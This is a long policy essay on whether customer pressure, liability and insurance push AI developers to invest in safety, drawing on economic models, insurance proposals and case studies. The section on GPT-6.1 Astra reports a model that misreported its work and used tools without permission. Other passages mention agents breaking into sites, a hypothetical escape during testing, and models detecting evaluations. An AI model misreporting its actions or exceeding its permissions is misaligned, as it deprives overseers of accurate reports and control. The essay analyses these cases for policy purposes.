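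| Similarity of the deployers' products (0 = unrelated, 1 = identical) | Safety data, as a multiple of the level that maximises industry profit | Safety data, as a multiple of the level that is best for firms and consumers together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.12 |

Deployers can invest more in safety than is best for the industry and still invest too little for society. When products differ a lot, they invest too little even without counting the direct harm accidents do to consumers. More competition doesn't always help, because adding deployers lowers each one's profit and so reduces how much safety training each finds worthwhile.

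The provider earns more from a safer model because deployers will pay more to use it, but it has to share the gain with them. If it captures half of each deployer's gain through a fixed subscription fee, ρ is ½, and the deployers still do some training themselves, it supplies only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has spent the money.

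In this example, the shortfall wastes money but does not make the products less safe. Each deployer supplies the missing data, so five firms pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The products do become less safe when there are enough deployers that the provider should do all the training.

When Tsoy adds rival providers, fees fall but the amount of safety training stays the same. This is almost the opposite of the result in the racing models, because Tsoy's providers win no prize for being first. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, though a very strict one could make deployers abandon AI or drive the provider out of business. A subsidy could address the provider's shortfall, at a cost to taxpayers.

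Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more data and cost the deployer money. Nobody can collect thousands of examples of an AI catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on people other than the deployer. The model therefore supports Kraprayoon's view that firms will partly fix failures that hurt their profits, but it gives no reason to expect the same for dangers that don't.

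### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

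The decision was awkward for OpenAI, which was about to hold its annual developer conference. The commercial cost is harder to judge. OpenAI gave up the chance to sell a better model, but it was not short of new products, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The risk of losing customers could be enough to explain the decision, even for a company with no concern for the public. An agent that misreports its work and uses services without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a business that bought it might not buy from the company again.

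OpenAI's reputation was also at stake. The company had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. It had already slowed its work in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and others. TechSpot points out that this came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down.

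Current law is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's published rules take account of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, but OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go "beyond current legal requirements". Jain justified the decision by citing the company's own standards rather than a legal duty. Fear of lawsuits or stricter future laws is harder to rule out.

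Staff conviction clearly played some part, since OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaks of "an incredible feeling of urgency" in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Staff conviction can also put commercial pressure on a company. If Amodei is right that some researchers choose employers for their safety practices, a company that overrules its safety team may lose people who are expensive to replace.

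All of these motives favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from this case which was decisive. A better test would be a model that customers want but that endangers outsiders, and Anthropic's Mythos comes closer to that. In April 2026 the company withheld Mythos from general release because the model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software, and gave access only to approved users working on cyber defence. Many other customers would presumably have paid for it, while most of the potential victims had no dealings with Anthropic. Customer demand therefore doesn't explain this decision well, which leaves reputation, law and conviction as possible motives.

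Companies sometimes hold back more than their customers require, but they can also change their minds. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Its restraint therefore depends partly on the least careful of its serious competitors, as firms' restraint does in the racing models.

### Safety that buyers can see

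The main objection to relying on customers is that they pay for safety only if they can observe it and it protects them. Even careful businesses now struggle to tell how safe an AI product is. Developers publish documents called model cards with new models, but the contents vary by company and the main readers are technical specialists. Independent evaluators also write mostly for researchers. Gertz and Kilcrease conclude that a business may unknowingly buy riskier AI than it wants, or buy no AI at all.

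Standards and audits could help a great deal with this. Gertz and Kilcrease want US government agencies to work with industry on standard evaluations, and OpenAI says it will develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". Once buyers trust an audit, the safest developer has a reason to publish its results. Buyers then become suspicious of developers that stay silent, so the next safest publishes too, and so on. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this process can reveal nearly all the information without a disclosure law.

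Auditing works only if it is cheap and hard to fool. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. A developer that helps write the audit standard may also prefer tests that its own models pass.

Better information does much less to address the other half of the objection. Suppose two models serve a bank equally well, but one would give more help to someone planning a biological attack. Even if the bank learned from a perfect audit which model was safer, it would have little reason to pay extra for that model, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm from an attack. Safeguards also cost money. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that they take up 5% to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models.

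An audit can still matter in such a case if another buyer acts on it. A government that cares about biological attacks can refuse to buy from developers that fail the audit, and other customers may also get a model that meets its requirements if developers find it cheaper to sell everyone the same one. The government would be acting as a customer rather than a regulator, but it would be spending public money to protect people outside the sale.

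## The case for liability and insurance

A third position is that if developers must pay for the harm they cause, they will fund the research that prevents it. A bank, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a model that gives less help to terrorists, but a developer would have a strong reason to build one if it had to pay for the damage from attacks its model aided.

Suppose a developer's models will do $300 million of damage to outsiders next year, and $50 million of research would halve it. Without liability, the developer would get nothing back for the $50 million. If it has to pay for the damage, the research saves it $150 million. The developer, which knows its own models best, then has a reason to find out which research is worth doing, so the government doesn't need to know.

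How much liability encourages safety research depends heavily on the legal rule. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by industry practice. A developer that matches its rivals may then pay nothing, even if research would have found a much better precaution. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it gains from finding new precautions. Under either rule, the victim must show whose system caused the harm, which is hard when several were involved.

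### Harm larger than the firm

Liability deters a developer too little when the harm it can cause exceeds its assets. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A $1 billion research programme that cut the chance to 0.8% would be worth $2 billion to society but only $100 million to the firm, so the firm would turn it down.

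One remedy is compulsory insurance. It has to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay. An insurer that bases the premium on risk makes the firm pay for some of the possible harm in advance, and can charge less if the firm becomes safer. Another remedy is to make rivals pay the damages that one firm cannot. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) sets out such a proposal for frontier developers, which would then have a reason to monitor one another. They might also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

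The table applies both remedies to the example, and adds a legal cap on damages for comparison. The insurance figure of $20 billion is roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

| Arrangement | Most that victims can collect ($bn) | Expected payment ($bn) | Saving if the chance of harm falls from 1% to 0.8% ($bn) |
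|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that can pay in full | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Developer worth $50bn | 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The same developer with $20bn of insurance | 70 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Five such developers that share liability | 250 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer worth $50bn, damages capped at $2bn | 2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Insurance makes little difference for a disaster of this size. One such claim would use up nearly all of the roughly $1.1 trillion in surplus capital that American property and casualty insurers together hold.

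Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem in the AI industry. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 and could have paid a $20 billion claim. Some start-ups probably could not, but Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a fair point about a $20 billion disaster, but it applies less to a $1 trillion one, which would exceed the net assets of even the largest of these companies.

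### What an insurer can do besides pay

An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, refuse to cover careless ones, or insist on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread methods of fire prevention. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that owners of American commercial property have more recently responded to rising premiums with measures such as putting on new roofs.

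Insurers sometimes pay for research too. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses this example to argue for compulsory AI insurance. The precedent is useful because pedestrians have no part in the sale of the car. Insurers care about them because nearly every state requires car owners to insure against harm to other people.

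Insurance can also reduce safety. A firm with cover has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can also reduce its payouts without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who help to keep damaging information about a breach hidden. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages.

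### When regulation by insurance works

Trout tries to work out when they do. The paper first asks what stops firms from taking enough care, and then whether an insurer would have both the means and the motive to correct it. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.)

The market already punishes small, frequent accidents that harm customers, so insurers have the least to add there. They are most useful for rare disasters that cost outsiders more than $100 million. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were of this kind.

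Besides the race for market share and research spillovers, Trout gives two reasons why developers take too little care to prevent such disasters. One developer's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, so each firm can rely on the others' caution. Developers are also subject to a winner's curse, since the one that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer doesn't care which developer wins the race, and it loses money if it underestimates the risk.

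An insurance requirement would achieve little if it made many companies carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would spread their attention thinly and exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion each, for named catastrophes, and would bar them from using subsidiaries as insurers. The developers would probably have to form a mutual insurer, because few ordinary insurers would sell so much cover. If the developers failed to form one, the government could make insurers offer cover jointly through a single association.

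Trout argues that requiring developers to join a mutual insurer would force them into "a joint venture on safety R&D". A single insurer that covers every frontier developer gains when any of them becomes safer, and no rival insurer can free-ride on its research. This would most likely benefit research on tests for dangerous capabilities and on methods for controlling AI agents that nobody fully trusts.

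Savings on claims alone would not pay for much research, though. If five developers each carry $2 billion of cover and each has a 1% chance a year of a disaster that uses all of it, the mutual's expected claims are $100 million a year. Research that halved the risk would save it $50 million a year. If each disaster did $1 trillion of harm, the same research would save society $25 billion a year. But the developers, who own the mutual, also stand to lose their own assets. If each has $50 billion at stake, halving the risk would save them another $1.25 billion a year in total. The case for a mutual therefore rests more on developers pooling their money than on premiums.

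### A mutual for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), an essay by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, brought this idea to Lawfare's policy readers in September 2026. The proposed mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. The essay argues that courts are slow and ill-equipped to judge AI, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, so no expert ever investigates what went wrong. The mutual's incident reviews would provide that investigation and make the findings available to every member.

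American nuclear power is the model for this approach. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The inspections now affect the premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, helped by a federal regulator that can revoke licences.

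The history also counts against relying on shared liability alone. Since 1975, federal law had required nuclear operators to share the cost of a large accident, but only after it happened. They did not create their mutual insurer or police one another effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident. This is why Trout wants developers to pay premiums from the start.

A mutual would also need protection from antitrust law. If rival developers agreed through their insurer not to release a model, a court might see this as similar to the joint slowdown that chatbot subscribers are already suing over. Trout expects a government mandate to protect cooperation on safety from antitrust law, which suggests that the mutual needs a statute even if every developer wants to join.

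### What insurers sell now

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from standard policies, while specialist insurers and start-ups sell separate cover for it (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries about these exclusions and proposes four government measures to build up the market. Insurers have also taken on AI risk without charging for it, because many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that the risk from AI agents is still largely unpriced.

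Brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for the AI failures seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Standard policies offer less protection against catastrophes, because they almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays on any one claim.

The best available price estimates come from Trout's conversations with insurers in 2025. A few insurers might cover a frontier developer against catastrophe for up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18 million to $30 million, whereas the same amount of ordinary cyber insurance typically costs $150,000 to $1.5 million. At 10%, an insurer would break even if it had to pay in full once every ten years, so much of the premium is presumably a charge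 for uncertainty about the odds. Trout expects almost no insurers to sell cover much above $500 million. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring.

### The federal government and liability

A federal liability shield would prevent victims from suing AI developers in some cases, or cap what they could collect. Even a $2 billion cap would cut the example firm's expected payment from $500 million to $20 million (last row of the earlier table).

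In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* found no consensus in Congress on regulating AI, and President Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri used a hearing to promote a coming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's stance as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican party. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

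Opposing new liability is different from granting a shield, since it leaves people free to sue under existing law. But the administration may be willing to give companies some protection. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, a White House task force urged agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Regulatory liability normally means penalties from agencies, so this would not by itself stop victims from suing.

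A law that caps the damages AI developers owe can require them to carry insurance in return, as American law does for nuclear operators. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on that law to propose three layers of cover: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the worst disasters. Trout accepts that a cap would lower premiums and thinks a high cap would do little harm to safety, because developers' efforts probably stop rising once the possible damages are large enough.

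### Where liability falls short

Although damages are paid only after harm occurs, a developer that expects to pay them has a reason to prevent it, and insurers charge premiums and carry out inspections before any accident. But a manager who thinks a disaster is ten times less likely than it is will also undervalue preventing it by a factor of ten. Some harm takes decades to appear, as asbestos poisoning did, and by then the firm may no longer exist. Nobody could collect damages for human extinction. Trout replies that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make the largest ones less likely, which is plausible where the two have the same causes.

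The lack of loss data is a bigger problem for insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points out that insurers normally need a stable record of past damage to set a price, and a new, fast-changing technology doesn't have one. Many customers also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. But insurers already price some disasters that have rarely or never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

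Insurers have a mixed record. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not seen the danger and lost heavily. Cyber insurers kept their payouts to about a third of premiums in 2017, despite two very large attacks, but they had excluded many of the worst cases. Insurers seem able to price a danger once they have recognised it, even with poor data. With AI, they may manage only a rough price based on a developer's size and the uses of its models. This would discourage developers from deploying models too widely but give them little reward for making any particular model safer.

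The hardest problem for this position is that liability does not reward knowledge that rivals can copy. The $100 million safety project described earlier was worth $15 million to each of five developers and $225 million to the public. If the developers were liable, in equal shares, for the harm the project would prevent, its value to each would rise from $15 million to $60 million. They could then profitably fund it together, but each would still prefer to let the others pay.

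A mutual could solve this by charging all five for the research. But Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products.

The choice between the three positions depends heavily on facts that theory can't settle. These include whether customers, investors and courts fixed earlier AI failures, and whether that protected anyone other than the buyer and seller. They also include how much developers already spend on safety research, and whether studying a model's unexpected abilities earns them enough to keep doing it. Liability does little if a foreign state steals a model and the damage falls on people who will never sue the model's developer, or if nobody can tell whose agent caused a loss. Where neither customers nor the threat of paying damages would change a developer's behavior, the remaining question is whether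 public money would buy better research than the market does.

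## Whether markets fixed customer-service errors and vehicle crashes

Kraprayoon gives poor service from chatbots and crashes by autonomous vehicles as examples of failures that companies fix on their own. Companies have fixed many such failures since 2022, some within days. Unhappy customers seem to have prompted most of the customer-service fixes, but regulators, prosecutors or juries were involved in almost all of the best-known vehicle cases.

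### A refund and a login policy that did not exist

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

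Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

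An award of that size gives an airline very little reason to improve its chatbot. The airline keeps C$650.88 from each misled customer who gives up, and repays that amount plus another C$161.14 to each one who wins. Leaving aside staff time and lost goodwill, if every case were like Moffatt's, the error would cost the airline money only if more than 80% of misled customers went to the tribunal.

The complaint itself seems to have had more effect. In February 2023, a year before the decision, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada was apparently more willing to correct the error than to compensate Moffatt. The case is also a doubtful example of an AI failure, because the chatbot may have been a simple scripted program. Air Canada never told the tribunal how it worked,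 and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Cursor, an AI programming tool sold by the start-up Anysphere, had a clear AI failure in April 2025, when its customer-support bot invented a login policy. Some users found that switching devices logged them out, and when they wrote to support, the bot, called "Sam", replied that this was expected under a new policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes how the news spread among developers and led to reports of cancelled subscriptions. A co-founder apologised publicly the same week. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue, fixed the logout bug and began labelling support emails written with AI.

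No court or regulator took part, so this case is about as close to pure market self-correction as possible. But Cursor's customers were unusually well placed to apply pressure, because they were programmers who could recognise a bug, compare notes on a public forum and move to a rival tool. The correction was also modest. Cursor kept using AI to answer support emails first, and labelling those answers warns customers about possible errors but doesn't prevent them.

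### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, corrected a wider problem with its customer service. In 2024 it announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents, and it stopped hiring for over a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person.

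No public authority ordered the change. A commentator quoted by CX Dive, a trade publication, attributes it to customers' growing frustration with impersonal service. Accounts differ on what the chatbot had done wrong. Goldman quotes a security executive who attributes the change to complaints about invented answers, but a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024 praised it for not inventing any. The writer complained that it recited documents and quickly handed customers to a human.

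Klarna's reversal was also small. The company started with two freelance agents and still called itself "AI-first". By November 2025 its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Klarna kept the savings and paid for some human help where customers had noticed the decline. Most self-correction is probably this limited, because a company has no commercial reason to keep improving its service once customers stop leaving.

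### Reversals and complaints in 2026

*Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (Stacker, 2026) suggests that companies often reverse their AI customer-service deployments. It reports a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in 10 countries. Among organisations that had deployed AI agents for customer service, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The share was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, perhaps because better monitoring finds more failures. Sinch, which conducted the survey and wrote the article, sells communications infrastructure and concludes that better infrastructure is the answer. The 74% figure is not an error rate, because a rollback could be anything from a brief pause to permanent closure.

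Sinch also found that 84% of the engineering teams working on these systems spend at least half their time on safeguards. If this figure is roughly right, companies that deploy AI already work hard to prevent errors their customers would see. Their effort also resembles the duplication in Tsoy's model, where each deployer pays for safety work that the provider could have done once.

Companies have a good reason to prevent chatbot failures, because many customers are reluctant to use a chatbot again after a bad experience. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would. Suppose a chatbot saves a company $4 per conversation and a customer would otherwise use it ten more times. If a failure has a 73% chance of driving that customer back to human agents, it costs the company about $29 on average, or the savings from about seven conversations.

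Gartner (2026) reported from the same survey that half of customers said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, although 87% said access to a human was essential. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI customer service saw no benefit from it. Even so, customer-service managers told Gartner (2026) that their AI spending had risen by 38%, while their overall budgets rose by 2%.

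These figures are mostly based on what people say, which can differ greatly from what they do. In Gartner's survey, 49% said they would have used a company chatbot if one had been available, but only 7% had used one in their latest dealings with customer service. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, describes a poll in which many Americans said that bad automated service could make them switch brands, but the poll's sponsor sells AI agents for customer service. A direct test of self-correction would need the share of wrong answers at the same companies over several years, which the surveys do not measure.

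### When users like the failure

Customer pressure corrects faults poorly when customers like the faulty product. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Users mocked the results online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. The company later said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release, but ordinary users in trials had liked it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

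In the same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. State attorneys general have since argued that the company did not do enough. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026 and eight others followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

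If the claims are true, a company left a serious failure uncorrected even though the victims were its own users and everyone knew who made the product. One possible reason is that such users are a small share of its customers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of about 800 million people, whether or not the chatbot had made their condition worse. OpenAI could lose all of them with almost no effect on its revenue. Many would not leave anyway, because someone in a crisis may value a chatbot that agrees with them. Their relatives are more likely to see the harm but have no subscription to cancel. They can sue, however, and a large award or a public trial could matter much more to OpenAI than the lost subscriptions.

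### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but its staff did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had intended the video to show the dragging and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits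 to run driverless cars.

Two days later Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, where regulators had not ordered it to, and said it needed to rebuild public trust. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. The next month it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 the company paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. It also paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

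Market pressure probably explains part of this, particularly the pause outside California and the decision to close. But passengers and investors could not have punished Cruise for the dragging before they knew about it, and Cruise had also left it out of its early statements to journalists. They did so only after the state, which could demand the video and suspend the permits, had exposed what happened.

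### Waymo's crash rates and recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides the best evidence that a company can make autonomous vehicles much safer than human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published.

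| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |

Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault, using reports that a federal order requires. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on similar streets, excluding freeways, and are adjusted for where Waymo drives within each city. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, so they probably make human drivers look somewhat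 safer than they are.

The comparison is also limited because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results are also weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over this distance at the U.S. rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked Waymo's crash record over about 50 million driverless miles. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though there was little data there. The institute and Waymo studied different periods and kinds of crash, so their figures need not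 match, but both found that Waymo's cars were considerably safer overall.

Waymo has still had to recall its cars several times, which usually means updating the software and formally notifying the regulator. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart, because the software misjudged how the truck would move as it was towed at an angle. Waymo changed the software within weeks and filed its first recall in February 2024. Later recalls followed collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains.

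The school-bus recall of December 2025 is more revealing, because Waymo's passengers had little reason to complain. When a car illegally passes a stopped school bus, its passengers arrive slightly earlier, and the danger falls on children who are not Waymo's customers. That autumn the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had done this about 20 times. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November and then recalled more than 3,000 cars, but the district recorded further violations after the update. Cameras on the buses supplied much of the evidence.

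### Tesla's verdict

In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, made up of $42.6 million for its share of the victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

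The two victims had bought nothing from Tesla, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere. The $243 million was only about 0.025% of Tesla's market value at the time of the verdict, which was roughly $1 trillion. Information was again a problem, because Tesla had said it could not find important crash data, which an expert for the victims' side recovered from the car.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, had already got Tesla to change Autopilot before the verdict. It began investigating the system in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. California later objected to how Tesla advertised the system, and in early 2026 the company stopped using the name Autopilot in its marketing there to avoid having its licence to sell cars suspended.

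Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. It had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA by January 2026, but asked the agency to keep descriptions of the early ones confidential. A crash count is hard to interpret without the distance driven, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Customers' suspicion of companies that withhold data has evidently been too weak to make the others publish their mileage.

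### Who forced the change

| Case | Who was harmed or at risk | What the company changed | Time taken | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A customer | Said it would update the chatbot; paid damages | 3 months; 15 months | Complaint; tribunal |
| Cursor | Customers | Fixed the bug and labelled AI replies | Days | Customers |
| Klarna | Customers | Hired some human agents | Over a year | Probably customers |
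| ChatGPT's flattering update | Users | Withdrew the update | 3 days | Users |
| Cruise | A pedestrian | Stopped driverless service | 22 to 24 days | State regulator |
| Waymo and school buses | Schoolchildren | Updated the software, with partial success | About 3 months | School district and federal regulator |
| Tesla Autopilot | Drivers and bystanders | Strengthened its warnings | Over 4 years after the Florida crash | Federal regulator |

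Customers applied most of the pressure when the failures affected them, and public authorities did when the failures also endangered other people. This pattern is only suggestive, because the seven cases are well known rather than randomly chosen. Newspapers rarely report on a company that quietly fixes a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt.

The market probably did more for vehicle safety than the table suggests. Alphabet paid for years of development before Waymo had much revenue, and it must have expected that few people would ride in a car that often crashed. Arizona has long asked much less of driverless-car companies than California does, yet Waymo has 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix. But California's strict rules may also protect people in Phoenix, because Waymo can use what it develops for California everywhere else.

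IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that autonomous-vehicle companies will cut corners without enough regulation and clear industry standards. It blames faulty software from Pony.ai, TuSimple and Cruise for crashes between 2021 and 2023. These companies needed the trust of customers and investors, so market pressure alone did not make them careful enough. But Waymo did much better than Cruise under much the same rules, so weak regulation cannot fully explain the crashes either.

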